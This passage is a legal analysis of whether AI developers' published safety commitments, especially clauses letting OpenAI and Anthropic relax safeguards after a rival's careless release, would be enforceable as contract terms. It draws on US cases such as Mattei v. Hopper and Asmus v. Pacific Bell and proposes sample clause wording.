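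The harder question is whether any open-weight model has reached High. Near-frontier scores on general benchmarks don't settle this, because OpenAI defines the threshold by how much a model raises the risk of severe harm in a particular area. A model might write excellent software and still give a novice little help with a pathogen, perhaps because its developer left the relevant material out of its training data. Anyone who says the trigger has occurred should be able to name the model, the capability area and the release date.

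A public adjustment by OpenAI would be the best evidence that the event has happened, since section 4.3 requires the company to acknowledge one. A customer who signs after OpenAI announces an adjustment in an area should assume that it gets only the remaining duty there. The lack of an announcement is some evidence that OpenAI has not used the override, but poor evidence about whether the event has happened. OpenAI could confirm that a rival had been careless and decide to change nothing, and it would then owe no announcement.

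### Trigger wording that would pass

A customer or foundation with enough bargaining power can deal with most of these problems in a few sentences:

> The developer will run the filter on every model it offers to the public. It may weaken the filter only if, after the date of this agreement, a company that it does not own, control or license releases a comparably dangerous model to the public without a comparable filter, and only while that model remains available in that form. The developer may not rely on a release that it materially helped cause by breaching this agreement or by sharing its models. The developer states that it knows of no such release at the date of signing.

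"After the date of this agreement" excludes earlier releases, including those that neither party has noticed. Excluding companies that the developer owns, controls or licenses removes the rivals whose releases it could arrange. A trigger limited to public releases is easier to observe than OpenAI's version, which also covers models that a rival has developed but not released.

The words "only while" restore the full duty if the rival adds a filter or withdraws its model. They do little after an open-weight release, because copies stay in circulation. A customer could ask for a named safeguard that stays in force after any release.

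The third sentence goes further than section 245 because it covers lawful sharing as well as breaches. A developer might reasonably resist extending it to published research, which could have contributed to almost any rival's model. The last sentence gives the customer a claim for misrepresentation if the developer already knew of a release, so the developer has a reason to check for one before signing.

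Broader phrases would not keep the trigger outside the developer's control. "If competitive conditions change" is too broad because those conditions change every week, partly because of the developer's own releases. "If the risk landscape has changed" has the same fault when it stands alone. Williston cites a court that enforced a promise "subject to all unavoidable or unforeseen causes," but a developer should be wary of the word "unforeseen." A rival's careless release may be unavoidable, but OpenAI and Anthropic could hardly call it unforeseen, since both have described that possibility in print.

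## Checking who decides that the event has happened

A developer that cannot cause a rival's release may still have the sole right to decide whether one has happened. Suppose the biosecurity foundation's contract lets the developer weaken its filter "if the developer determines that a rival has released a comparably dangerous model without a comparable filter." Read literally, that clause requires only a determination, not a release. If nobody can challenge the determination, the developer is nearly as free as the bottler in *Miami Coca-Cola*.

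Courts have long dealt with similar wording in satisfaction clauses, which make a duty depend on one party's judgment that something is satisfactory or has occurred. They usually uphold these clauses because they don't accept the party's word as final.

### Two buyers who could say no

In the California Supreme Court's *Mattei v. Hopper* (1958), Peter Mattei was planning a shopping center next to Amelia Hopper's land. She offered to sell it to him for $57,500, and he accepted the same day. He paid a $1,000 deposit and had 120 days to complete the purchase, which was "subject to Coldwell Banker & Company obtaining leases satisfactory to the purchaser." Before the 120 days ran out, Hopper's lawyer told Mattei that she would not sell. Mattei got his leases and offered the rest of the price, but she did not hand over the deed. The trial court ruled for Hopper, holding that the agreement was illusory.

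The Supreme Court reversed. Justice Spence reasoned that Mattei was not free to withdraw "at his own unrestricted pleasure" because he had to judge the leases in good faith, and that duty was enough consideration for Hopper's promise. Two earlier California appeals decisions had suggested that such a clause needs an objective standard that a court can apply. Spence disapproved of that suggestion because the earlier judges had overlooked good faith, which is also a standard.

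Most of the older satisfaction cases concerned something the other party had to deliver. In *Mattei*, Hopper had no part in supplying the leases, and the court said this made no difference. That makes it easier to apply *Mattei* to an override clause, since the foundation does not supply a rival's release either.

The buyer had even more control in the Washington Court of Appeals' *Omni Group, Inc. v. Seattle-First National Bank* (1982). Omni, a property developer, agreed to buy the Clarks' land, subject to a feasibility report by an engineer and an architect of its choice. The deal would be void unless Omni notified the Clarks within fifteen days that the report was satisfactory. Omni decided not to get the report. The Clarks later backed out and argued that Omni had never promised anything, since it could have ended the deal by not sending the notice.

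The court ordered the sale to go ahead. It held that Omni had to make a good-faith attempt to obtain a report of the kind usual in the trade, and that Omni did not have "unfettered discretion" in judging the report. If the report was satisfactory, Omni had to send the notice and buy. The court also cited a California case in which a lawyer could drop a client if, "in his opinion," an investigation showed that the defendant was not liable. That wording is very close to "if the developer determines."

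Omni's decision to waive the report did not help it on this point, because the court noted that a party cannot create a contract by waiving the condition that made its promise illusory. An AI developer therefore couldn't make an illusory commitment binding by announcing, after a dispute began, that it would never use its override.

Like Mobil, Mattei and Omni wanted to go ahead, so neither court had to decide whether a refusal was genuine.

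### Honest dissatisfaction and reasonable dissatisfaction

Courts judge a refusal by one of two standards. The honesty standard requires that the party really be dissatisfied, however unusual its reasons. The reasonableness standard also requires that a reasonable person in its position would be dissatisfied.

*Mattei* divides the cases by subject. The reasonableness standard applies to commercial value or quality, operative fitness and mechanical utility. The honesty standard applies to matters of fancy, taste and judgment. Spence applied the honesty standard to the leases because a buyer would have to weigh their length, renewal options, restrictions and rents, as well as the tenants' finances and types of business.

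Section 228 of the second Restatement favors the reasonableness standard whenever applying it is practicable. The Alaska Supreme Court's *Kennedy Associates, Inc. v. Fischer* (1983) shows how that preference works when a party refuses approval. Kennedy, an adviser to several pension trusts, agreed to provide 90% of a $1.25 million loan to Richard and Teri Fischer on an Anchorage building that they leased to the state's fish and game department. The commitment was subject to Kennedy's inspection and approval of the building. Kennedy hired an independent contractor, who rated the building "poor," partly because it would be hard to convert for other tenants, and Kennedy withdrew.

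Relying on *Mattei*, the trial judge asked only whether Kennedy had been honest. The Supreme Court thought he should have asked whether Kennedy's dissatisfaction was reasonable, because this was a commercial judgment and the contract did not call for a personal one. Kennedy still won because the building was in bad condition. It supported its case with a written report, and Fischer had almost nothing to set against it except his own opinion.

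The evidence of honesty in *Kennedy* is as useful as the legal standard. The court quoted a comment to section 228 that "the dissatisfaction must be with the circumstance and not with the bargain." Kennedy had relied on an unbiased inspector, acted promptly and given its reasons. Long-term interest rates were also falling when it withdrew, so it had, if anything, a reason to keep a loan at 13.125%. An AI developer will usually have the opposite incentive, because dropping a safeguard saves money and computing power. A court would therefore have more reason to suspect that the developer was unhappy with the bargain and was using a rival as an excuse.

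The choice of state law could matter, because a commercial judgment with many factors must be honest under *Mattei* but reasonable under *Kennedy*. If California law applies to OpenAI or Anthropic, the developer has the easier test to meet. But an override clause usually combines several findings, and a California court might not treat them all alike. Whether a rival has released a model is a plain fact. Anyone with access can test whether the rival's filter blocks a given set of requests, so that finding is about performance, much like mechanical utility. Deciding whether two companies' safeguards are "comparable" overall is closer to judging a set of leases, and a finding that total risk in the world has not meaningfully risen is even harder to check against a reasonable person's view.

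### "As is feasible" and "deems feasible"

Drafters can avoid much of this by leaving the promisor's judgment out of the condition. The Tennessee Supreme Court's December 2024 decision in *Pharma Conference Education, Inc. v. State of Tennessee* depended on that choice of words. In 2016 Pharma, which ran continuing education programs, agreed with the University of Tennessee's Health Science Center to produce as many programs "as is feasible." The two soon fell out, and the university ended the agreement before any program took place, although the contract required a year's written notice. When Pharma sued, the state argued that Pharma had promised nothing because it could decide that no program was feasible.

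The state's claims commission accepted that argument around 2021, and the court of appeals agreed in 2023. The state's Supreme Court then reversed the appeals ruling, so it is no longer good law. Justice Sarah Campbell wrote that "feasible" means capable of being done, which depends on things like venues, speakers and resources. If Pharma had produced no programs, a court could have used those facts to decide whether it had broken its promise.

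The state had relied on a 1955 Alabama case in which a lumber company promised logs in such quantities as it "deems feasible and economical." The Alabama court held that promise illusory. Campbell distinguished the case because the lumber company could decide for itself what was feasible, whereas Pharma's promise depended on what was actually feasible.

In an override clause, "if a rival releases" is like "as is feasible," and "if we deem that a rival has released" is like the logs. A California court might still uphold the second version by requiring an honest judgment, as in *Mattei*, though that approach is hard to reconcile with the Alabama decision. A customer who can get "we deem" struck from the clause avoids this dispute.

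The ruling also limits how far a developer's own people can change the meaning of a clause afterwards. Pharma's president had agreed in a deposition that deciding what was feasible was Pharma's "sole determination." Campbell gave this no weight, much as the Minnesota court in *Pine River* disregarded what the bank's president had privately meant. A court would probably also disregard an executive's testimony that the company had always considered itself the only judge of its rivals.

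The case is weaker support for a claim based on a published safety framework for two reasons. Tennessee presumes by statute that signed written contracts have consideration, but nobody signs a framework with its readers. The court also sent the case back for a decision on whether the parties had ever agreed on the same thing, so Pharma had not yet won.

### A promise to keep the mills open while they made a profit

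A condition without the words "we deem" can still fail the people who relied on it if its terms are undefined. In the Sixth Circuit's *Local 1330, United Steel Workers of America v. United States Steel Corporation* (1980), the disputed word was "profitable."

U.S. Steel ran two old mills in Youngstown, Ohio, with 3,500 workers. From September 1977 its local managers told the workers, over a telephone line for staff, that the mills' survival was "absolutely dependent upon their being profit-makers." In response, the workers raised productivity, let the company combine jobs, and accepted an unpopular shift schedule that cut its energy costs. In April 1978 the superintendent announced a monthly profit, and in June 1979 the company's chairman said on television that the Youngstown plant was operating "in the black." That November the company announced that it would close the mills, and one worker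 heard the news on the day he bought a house.

The unions had no written contract on the point, so they argued that the workers had relied on a promise to keep the mills open if they became profitable. To show profit, the unions subtracted only the direct costs of making the steel from revenue. By that measure, the mills had made about $32.6 million in 1979 and would make $32.4 million in 1980. The company also subtracted depreciation, selling and administrative costs, and taxes, and projected a loss of $9.4 million for 1980.

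Both sides accepted the production figures but disagreed about what to deduct. The trial judge accepted the company's definition because the unions had not shown bad faith or given him reason to think the definition unreasonable. The appeals court agreed and decided the contract claim on that ground. It acknowledged that Youngstown's own managers had used the workers' measure to set the goal and to announce that the workers had met it. But it held that the workers could not reasonably have expected the company to keep mills open on that basis, and it read the promise "in the context of normal corporate profit accounting."

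"Comparable safeguards" could cause the same kind of dispute. A rival's filter might block as many dangerous requests as the developer's but be easier to get around. The developer could call it inferior and a customer could call it comparable, both citing accurate test results. A "significant lead" might be measured in months, computing power, or benchmark scores. Without a definition in the commitment, a court may accept any reasonable one that the developer adopts in good faith. Press statements might not help the customer much, since the steelworkers lost even though the chairman had spoken on television.

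The trial judge remarked that if he had been interpreting "profit" in a written contract, he would perhaps have had to choose a meaning, which is a good reason to define the term in the agreement. The unions also lost because they had failed to prove profitability. A customer might be in a better position, because a developer that relies on an override is offering an excuse, and the Pennsylvania court in *DiBenedetto* expected the buyer to prove his excuse. It is safer for the contract to specify who has to prove what.

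### Grading the developers' evidence words

OpenAI and Anthropic describe how good their evidence about rivals must be instead of writing "we deem." Their phrases vary widely in strength. An outsider can hold a developer to such a phrase only by proving a claim false, and rivals keep most of the relevant facts secret.

| Wording | What it does | What an outsider could prove | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
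| "Rigorously confirm" (OpenAI) | Lets OpenAI lower safeguards | That no such model exists, that a released model has comparable protections, or that OpenAI made no serious check | Strongest |
| "Strong evidence" that one competitor has a much better safeguard (Anthropic) | Starts a duty to try to match it | That the competitor had published the safeguard and its results | Fair |
| "Strong evidence" that every competitor at the frontier is careful (Anthropic) | Starts a duty to match them and delay as needed | Very little, since one competitor's secret weakness is enough to prevent the duty | Weak |
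| "Clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model (Anthropic) | Starts a duty to delay as needed | Very little, since the claim is about rivals' unannounced plans | Weak |
| "As far as we can tell" | Limits any claim to what the developer knows | That the developer knew better or did not look | Weak |
| "No longer believe we have a significant lead" (Anthropic) | Ends the duty to delay | That the company still believed it | Weakest |

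"Rigorously confirm" is the strongest wording because people don't normally speak of confirming something that isn't true. A court could therefore require both a real release and a serious check, whereas "determine" or "conclude" would require only the developer's opinion. "Rigorously" also makes the method of checking relevant, so a customer who sued could demand OpenAI's test records and show that its staff had only read a news article.

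Where Anthropic's commitments use "strong" or "clear" evidence as the trigger for a duty, a claimant would have to prove that Anthropic had that evidence. "Clear" may be slightly more demanding than "strong," since American courts use "clear and convincing evidence" for a standard above the ordinary civil one, but the difference probably wouldn't decide a case.

A claimant could argue that Anthropic isn't allowed to avoid finding out whether the event has happened. Omni couldn't have escaped its purchase by never asking for a report, and Anthropic has promised its best efforts to work out how far careful competitors have reduced risk. But that promise applies only once the duty has begun, and requiring a company to investigate its competitors would go further than requiring it to commission a report on a piece of land.

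The phrase "as far as we can tell" would be useful in a document that also described how the developer had checked whether the event had happened. Without that description, it protects a developer that never checked, unless a court implies a duty to investigate.

The belief about a significant lead is the hardest claim to disprove, because it refers to no evidence. *Mattei* would still require the belief to be genuine. The best evidence against it would be Anthropic's own statements at the time, such as an internal forecast or investor presentation that put its nearest competitor a year behind. But without a definition of "significant," the company could answer that a year was no longer enough.

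### Whether good faith makes the trigger redundant

If good faith was enough to make Mattei's promise binding, it might also be enough for a promise with an unconditioned override. A developer that may drop its filter "at any time" still owes the general duty of good faith, so it would have to act honestly in doing so. On this view, its promise is binding without any trigger, and a customer gains little by bargaining for one. *Sylvan Crest* gives this argument some support, because the court found a limit in a power to cancel "at any time."

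A requirement of honesty constrains a party only if the commitment specifies what the party must be honest about. Mattei had to be honest about leases, and Kennedy about a building. A developer with an unconditioned override has not said what would justify using it, so "we wanted the computing power for something else" is an honest reason. The first Restatement, which the California Supreme Court quoted, requires the promisor's dissatisfaction to be with the performance, because otherwise he may only have become "dissatisfied with the contract." A developer can use an unconditioned override merely because it is dissatisfied with the contract.

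If the contract names a triggering event, the court can test the developer's honesty against a fact. For example, an internal message might read, "We need to free up compute, so find a competitor we can point to." That message would be damaging if the contract let the developer remove a safeguard only after a rival's release, and the customer could also check whether the rival's model exists and what its filter does. If the contract allowed removal at any time, the message would prove only that the developer used its right.

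Relying on good faith alone is also circular. Tennessee argued in *Pharma* that the duty of good faith arises only once the parties have an enforceable contract, so it can't supply the consideration that creates one. The Tennessee Supreme Court did not decide this question because the word "feasible" was enough by itself. A customer whose clause names the triggering event doesn't need the question decided either.

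The objection is stronger against an override that names a subject but no outside event, such as "we may remove the filter if we judge that it no longer prevents serious harm." Under *Mattei*, a commitment with that clause would probably still be binding. Adding a rival's release as a condition wouldn't be needed for consideration, but it would give the customer something to check. How much it adds depends on how the clause defines the event, as the Youngstown workers found.

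Good faith probably does not stop a developer from weakening its filter to save money if the clause's only condition is that a rival has released an unfiltered model, and one has. If the clause also requires a judgment about risk, as OpenAI's does, the customer can also challenge whether the developer honestly holds that judgment.

### Wording that would pass

The most reliable solution is to let someone else decide. Construction contracts have long done this with architects' certificates, and the Restatement's examples in *Breach* show how far a court will defer to such a person. An owner promises to pay $20,000 for repairs once his architect is satisfied and issues a certificate. If the architect honestly refuses, the owner owes nothing, even if other experts think the work is fine. But the owner must pay if the architect admits to being satisfied and still withholds the certificate, or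 if the two colluded. He must also pay if the work ought to have satisfied the architect, but the architect never inspected it properly or made a gross mistake about the facts.

An AI contract could use an outside evaluator in the same way:

> The developer may weaken the filter only after an evaluator has tested the rival's released model and reported in writing, with reasons, that it is at least as capable as the developer's model on the tests in Schedule 1 and that its filter blocks less than half of the requests in Schedule 2. The parties must choose the evaluator together, and neither may control it. If the evaluator cannot test the model, the developer will keep the filter. In any dispute, the developer must prove that it has met these conditions.

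The schedules supply the kind of definition that "profit" lacked in Youngstown. The parties would probably let the evaluator keep Schedule 2 confidential, since a list of dangerous biology requests is itself a hazard. The sentence about an evaluator who cannot test the model puts the burden of rivals' secrecy on the developer, as does OpenAI's "rigorously confirm."

The customer also gives something up, because it is probably bound by a debatable conclusion if the evaluator tested the model properly and reached that conclusion honestly. In the Restatement's example, the architect's honest refusal to approve the work counted against the contractor even though other experts admired it. Joint selection of the evaluator is therefore worth negotiating for, although that architect worked for the owner and his refusal still counted. The developer may object that testing takes time while its rival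 is already selling. A thirty-day deadline for the report would answer that objection, provided the filter stays in place if the evaluator misses the deadline.

A customer without the bargaining power to get an outside evaluator can ask for a smaller change: "if the developer reasonably determines, from test results that it will share with the customer." The word "reasonably" resolves the difference between *Mattei* and *Kennedy* in the customer's favor, and the customer can have its own expert examine the shared results. The phrase "in its sole judgment" would resolve it in the developer's favor. U.S. Steel's written agreement with its unions used almost exactly those words about closing a plant, and under the Alaska court's approach, such express terms can displace the reasonableness standard.

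## Checking for a general power to amend that bypasses the condition

A conditioned override restrains a developer only if the developer has no wider power to do the same thing. A general amendment power is a right, separate from any override clause, to rewrite the whole framework. A developer with this power can drop a safeguard even if it has accepted a precise trigger and an independent evaluator. Suppose the foundation's developer may weaken its filter only after a rival's release but may also revise its safety policy at any time. It could then delete the filter from the policy to save money, without waiting for a rival.

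In the closest decided case, the California Supreme Court's *Asmus v. Pacific Bell* (2000), an employer promised to keep a policy until a certain kind of event occurred, then ended it even though no such event had occurred.

### Pacific Bell's promise of job security

In 1986 the telephone company Pacific Bell adopted a job-security policy for its managers. Managers who kept meeting the company's expectations would get retraining and another management position if their jobs disappeared. The company would maintain the policy so long as there was "no change that will materially affect Pacific Bell's business plan achievement." In questions and answers attached to the policy, the company said this phrase was not meant to be an "easy out" and referred to major changes in the economy or public policy that could threaten the viability of the business.

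In January 1990 the chief executive warned managers that the policy might end. In October 1991 the company announced that it would end the policy on April 1, 1992, to be more flexible and compete better. It replaced the policy with a new layoff program that included severance pay and larger pensions.

Sixty former managers sued. The 52 who had signed releases lost. For the other eight, the federal trial judge held that Pacific Bell had to respect the condition it had written. Pacific Bell then chose not to argue that the condition had occurred. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, therefore asked the state's highest court whether an employer may end such a policy, once it is part of the employment contract, "even though the specified condition has not occurred."

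The California Supreme Court answered yes by four votes to three. Justice Chin's majority opinion set these limits:

- The condition must be one of indefinite duration.
- The employer must have kept the policy for a reasonable time.
- It must give reasonable notice of the change.
- It must not interfere with vested benefits, meaning benefits that employees have already earned, such as a pension.

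Pacific Bell met all of these requirements. The policy had lasted about six years, managers had nearly six months' formal notice, and no court had treated a private employer's job-security policy as a vested benefit. The company also didn't have to give the managers anything extra in exchange for the change, because they accepted the new terms by continuing to work. The Ninth Circuit then applied this answer and ruled for Pacific Bell in its own opinion in *Asmus v. Pacific Bell*.

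### Why the promise was still not illusory

The managers had argued that if Pacific Bell could change the policy on its own, its promise was illusory. Chin called them "only partly correct." He agreed that a contract is unenforceable if one party has an unqualified right to modify or end it. But the promise can still be real if the power to end the contract is subject to limits such as fairness and reasonable notice. Pacific Bell also had to follow the policy while it remained in force, so the managers had received something of value.

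A promise can therefore be good consideration even if its condition restrains nobody. The notice requirement kept Pacific Bell's promise from being illusory, just as thirty days' notice did in the first Restatement's example of the agent. If the foundation's developer can amend its policy on reasonable notice, it has promised to run the filter until the notice expires. That promise is real, but how long it lasts no longer depends on a rival's release.

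Because a developer must follow the policy until it ends, a claimant can also check for a breach by comparing dates. One that removes its filter on Monday and publishes the amendment on Friday has broken its commitment for four days, whatever the amendment allows afterwards.

The parties' arguments about amendment can also reverse, depending on who is suing. A developer that wants to escape its commitment benefits from arguing that its power to amend is unlimited, because then it promised nothing. If it were suing for an unpaid grant, it would have to argue that the power has limits.

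### The dissent

Chief Justice George thought the majority had not answered the Ninth Circuit's question, which was about a condition that had not occurred. The majority had instead decided that the condition was too vague to fix how long the policy would last, because it "did not state an ascertainable event that could be measured in any reasonable manner."

George replied that Pacific Bell could measure its own earnings and had described the condition to the Ninth Circuit as "a specific economic standard" for layoffs. It had also conceded that the condition had not occurred, which would make little sense if the condition could not be measured. He cited older California cases enforcing contracts that were to last as long as goods found "ready sale," or for a period tied to the end of a war. Any remaining doubt should have counted against Pacific Bell, since it wrote the condition.

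He also objected to the general rule because it would let an employer offer job security when labor was scarce and withdraw it in a downturn, when employees needed it most. In his view, an employer can reduce a right that employees already have only if they agree and get something new in return. He distinguished *Pine River*, the Minnesota handbook case, because the employer there had added a protection and the employee had given continued work in return.

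George's argument about measurement is stronger than the majority's. The majority dealt with the point in a single paragraph and did not explain why a large company couldn't measure a serious fall in its earnings. But George's opinion is a dissent, and a California trial judge has to follow the majority.

### Courts that disagree

According to the opinions in *Asmus*, most courts in other states that had considered the question by 2000, including those in Michigan, South Carolina and Washington, let employers change such policies on reasonable notice. Michigan's court relied on public policy rather than contract law. South Carolina's court reasoned that employers need some way to adapt their handbooks to changing needs.

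The highest courts of Arizona, Connecticut, Illinois and Wyoming disagreed. In the Illinois case, *Doyle v. Holy Cross Hospital* (1999), the employer had added a disclaimer to its handbook. The court held that the disclaimer didn't bind existing employees, because the hospital had given them nothing in return for the rights they lost. The Connecticut court pointed out that an employee who objects to a cut can only resign or keep working, and loses the benefit either way, so staying at work doesn't prove consent.

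Arizona's *Demasse v. ITT Corp.* (1999) is the most useful of these for a claim against an AI developer because the employer had expressly reserved the right to amend or cancel its handbook. The handbook protected senior employees in a layoff. The company replaced that rule with one based on ability and performance, and ten days later laid off the employees who sued. The Arizona court held that once a handbook term has become part of the contract, the employer can't change it alone. Otherwise the employer could alter the term and fire the employee on the same day, which would make the original promise illusory.

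An employee in Arizona could therefore challenge an amendment that an employee in California would probably have to accept. A lawyer should check for later decisions in the relevant state, since *Asmus* is more than 25 years old.

### Whether a rival's release is an "ascertainable event"

The majority's rule in *Asmus* covers only conditions of indefinite duration, so it does not let a California developer change every conditioned commitment at will. Pacific Bell conceded at oral argument that it could not have unilaterally canceled a policy of definite duration. Under the majority's test, a future event fixes a definite duration only if it is "an ascertainable event which necessarily implies termination."

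A rival's public release of an unfiltered model is much easier to ascertain than a change in "business plan achievement." OpenAI would also find it awkward to call the section 4.3 trigger unmeasurable after writing that it would "rigorously confirm" that trigger. But a claimant shouldn't rely too heavily on this argument, because George made a similar one about Pacific Bell's own words and lost.

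It is harder to show that a release "necessarily implies termination." Under section 4.3, OpenAI "could" adjust its safeguards after a rival's release, so the release permits a change but doesn't end the commitment. A court might conclude that the commitment has no definite end and that OpenAI may amend it on reasonable notice. The wording "This commitment ends when a rival releases such a model" would fit the majority's test better, but it would be worse for anyone who wants the commitment to last.

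Anthropic's duty to delay when it is in the lead resembles Pacific Bell's policy more closely. It lasts until Anthropic no longer believes it has a "significant lead," and a court could easily say that nobody can measure that.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic amend their frameworks

Pacific Bell had not expressly reserved a right to end its policy early, but the court implied one. OpenAI and Anthropic have both told readers to expect changes.

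OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) describes the framework as "a living document." In April 2025 the company still expected to update it. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decisions on safeguards and presumably also decides on changes to the text.

OpenAI began rewriting its framework in August 2026, and its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites the Hugging Face breach and the early evidence about Astra as reasons for urgency. Neither involves a rival's careless release, so neither would have allowed OpenAI to lower a safeguard under section 4.3. But OpenAI did not need section 4.3 to reopen the whole framework. Constantin reported that OpenAI has promised to involve outside organizations in the revision, but that doesn't give them a veto.

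Anthropic's procedure is more formal. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, propose a change. The board approves it "in consultation with" the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body of trustees that elects some of the company's directors. Anthropic must publish the new version by the date it takes effect and record the differences in a change log.

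These steps make careless or secret changes less likely and let outsiders see what changed, but they restrain Anthropic very little in contract law. A company acts through its board, so the board's decision is the company's own. Anthropic must consult the Trust but doesn't need its consent. Publication on the effective date resembles the bottler's letter in *Miami Coca-Cola*, which put no burden on the bottler and gave the other side no advance notice.

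The Trust has more power over some individual decisions than over the policy itself. If Anthropic decides to proceed with a model largely because rivals' models already pose similar risks, the board and the Trust must both approve the risk report explaining the decision. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by the AI policy research group GovAI, describes this as an additional oversight commitment for special cases. But the board could amend the policy to remove the approval requirement, and the policy requires it only to consult the Trust first. The Trust's influence over who sits on the board may be a better protection than its role in amendments.

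Anthropic can also depart from some commitments without an amendment. When a risk report describes a safeguard, the company promises either to keep its practice in line with the description or to "track and report" noteworthy deviations, generally in a later report. Reports come out every three to six months, so a reader might learn of a change months after it happened. Anthropic adds that it "should make a strong attempt" to prevent lasting changes from significantly increasing risk, which is weaker than promising that they won't.

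### The February 2026 rewrite

Anthropic relaxed its policy before 2026 without relying on a competitor's actions. In October 2024 it lengthened the interval between comprehensive evaluations from three months to six. It had completed its latest round three days late and said the longer interval would avoid rushed work. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each higher safety level by the time it built models at the level below. In May 2025 it excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats that one of its security standards had to cover. The note about competitors was in force throughout, so it was never Anthropic's only way to relax a commitment.

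The February 2026 rewrite went much further. Anthropic withdrew its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, although it said the situation it feared, in which careless rivals carry on during a pause, had not yet arisen. Pacific Bell similarly ended its promise to become more competitive, but conceded that the event it had named had not happened.

Anthropic's main reason for the change was the collective action problem among developers. It also gave a more technical reason: fixed lists of required controls had proved too rigid for future models whose risks it couldn't yet describe. Making the change early has some merit, because a company that rewrites its policy before a crisis can explain itself calmly, and the public learns that it can no longer count on the old commitment.

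The old note about competitors strengthens Nathan Calvin's complaint about the lost unilateral commitments. If rivals had gone ahead without safeguards, Anthropic could have invoked the note and explained which rival had done what. By amending the policy first, it avoided having to show that anything had happened. Anthropic could have prepared for that situation without giving up the commitment before it arose.

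Anthropic could fairly answer a charge of deception by pointing out that its policy had always warned of such revisions. That answer doesn't help someone who read the commitment as a promise, because the warning is what makes the promise weak.

An employee who joined because of the old commitment would have trouble suing over it even if it had been a term of the job, which is doubtful. Under *Asmus*, a court would ask whether the policy had been in force for a reasonable time and whether employees got reasonable notice of the change. The policy had been in force for almost two and a half years, which is probably long enough. The employee has a better argument about notice, because Anthropic's version history shows that the update took effect the day it was made, February 24, 2026. But staff may have known earlier, and it isn't clear how much notice is enough, since the six months Pacific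 Bell gave was more than reasonable.

A smaller amendment in July 2026 fits the employment cases better. The policy had required Anthropic to share fully unredacted risk reports with all regular-clearance staff. Version 3.4 reduced this to at least 200 employees because some of the information was very sensitive and the company was growing. Staff outside that group lost access that the policy had promised them directly. An Illinois court might ask what Anthropic gave them in return, while a California court would probably ask only about time and notice.

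### Whether the specific clause limits the general power

If a framework contains both a conditioned override and a general amendment power, a court has to decide how they fit together.

The claimant would argue that the specific clause limits the general power. Under section 203 of the Restatement, courts give specific terms more weight than general language and prefer a reading that leaves no term without effect. The three limits OpenAI accepted on any adjustment under section 4.3 would be nearly pointless if it could avoid them by publishing a new version. George read Pacific Bell's policy this way, reasoning that the company had promised to maintain it so long as the change did not occur, and had not presented the change as one of several reasons for ending it.

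The developer would argue that the override governs what it may do while the framework is in force, and that the amendment power governs whether the framework stays in force. Pacific Bell made the same argument in the Ninth Circuit, saying that its condition described one possible duration for the policy and did not limit its right to change the policy, including the policy's duration. On this view, the override still has a use. Anthropic's old note, for example, could have let the company respond to a careless rival without a full revision and a board vote.

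For a published framework, the developer's reading is probably right, at least in California. Courts prefer specific terms to general ones mainly when the two conflict, and a rule about adjusting safeguards doesn't clearly conflict with a statement that the document will change. Readers of a "living document" can't reasonably assume that its text is permanent. The claimant has a better chance in a state like Arizona, if a court accepts that the commitment became part of a contract.

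Chin drew his rule from unilateral contracts, in which only one side makes a promise, and said that ending a contract still requires new consideration when both sides have made promises. So if the foundation and the developer sign an agreement exchanging promises about the filter, the developer can't revise it alone unless a term allows it. The foundation loses this protection if the agreement refers to the developer's safety policy "as updated from time to time." Those words bring the general amendment power into the contract, and a court may read them as the foundation's advance consent to whatever the developer publishes.

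### Wording that would settle it

The answer depends mostly on a sentence or two that neither section 4.3 nor Anthropic's Appendix A contains.

| Wording | Probable effect on the condition |
|---|---|
| "Nothing in the competitor clause limits our right to revise this framework." | The developer can bypass it |
| "This is a living document." | The developer can probably bypass it, at least in California |
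| "We may revise this framework on 90 days' public notice." | The developer can bypass it after 90 days, but has made a real promise for that period |
| "We may revise this framework, but no revision will lower this safeguard unless the trigger has occurred." | The condition holds, unless the developer can also revise this sentence |
| A signed contract that fixes the version of the framework by date | The condition holds |

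The sentence that protects the safeguard also has to protect itself. Otherwise the developer can amend twice, first deleting the sentence and then lowering the safeguard. A contract with the foundation could deal with this directly:

> The December 1, 2026 version of the developer's safety policy is part of this agreement for three years. The developer may revise its policy, but no revision reduces its duties under this agreement. It may strengthen the filter at any time but may weaken it only as the competitor clause allows. Only a document signed by both parties can change this paragraph.

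The date prevents later versions from replacing the one the foundation relied on. The three-year term removes the difficulty in *Asmus*, because the commitment is no longer indefinite, even if the rival's release never happens.

The developer may fairly object that it can't freeze its safety practices for three years. Filters become outdated, and a general amendment power also lets a company become stricter. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report, describes OpenAI's claim that it paused training of its most capable models even though this hurt its competitive position and it didn't know whether other laboratories had comparable standards. The sentence about strengthening the filter allows such decisions. If the developer needs to replace the filter, the parties could let it use any substitute that the evaluator finds at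 least as protective.

A developer that wants its published framework to carry more weight could also change its amendment procedure. Anthropic could require the Trust's consent, instead of consultation, before it lowers a safeguard without a triggering event. That would give a veto to people the chief executive does not control, though a court might ask how independent the trustees are. Either company could promise ninety days' public notice of any change that weakens a commitment, which would give employees and customers time to object or leave. Some statutes restrict how a developer may change its framework even if it has no contract with anyone, but a developer can adopt both limits without waiting for a law.

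## Working out what a breach of the conditioned promise would be worth

Suppose a customer has a signed contract that passes every test so far. The developer must run its filter for a year unless a rival publicly releases a comparable model without one, and it can't escape this duty by amending the contract. In the fifth month, the developer turns the filter off and claims that such a release has occurred. The customer could sue and win but still collect very little, because it may be unable to show that the missing filter caused it any loss.

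### Who has to prove whether a rival released its model

Lawyers traditionally call an event that starts a duty a condition precedent, and the claimant has to prove that it occurred. An event that ends a duty is a condition subsequent. In an example from LawShelf, a legal teaching site, a pitcher agrees to play for a team until he receives an offer from a league abroad. According to *Effect Of Breach Of Condition*, a section of an older treatise, the party resisting the contract has to show that such an event more likely than not occurred.

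In *Gray v. Gardner* (1821), buyers of oil had promised to pay an extra $5,198, but the promise was to be void if a certain quantity of oil reached certain ports by a set day. The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court held that the buyers had to prove the oil had arrived, and that otherwise "the promise remains good." It followed the same rule in *Thayer v. Connor* (1862). The court in *Gray* also read the event strictly, so a ship had not arrived until it dropped anchor, however close to port it was. By the same reasoning, a rival's announcement of a coming model would not free the developer from its promise, and a preview for a few testers probably wouldn't either.

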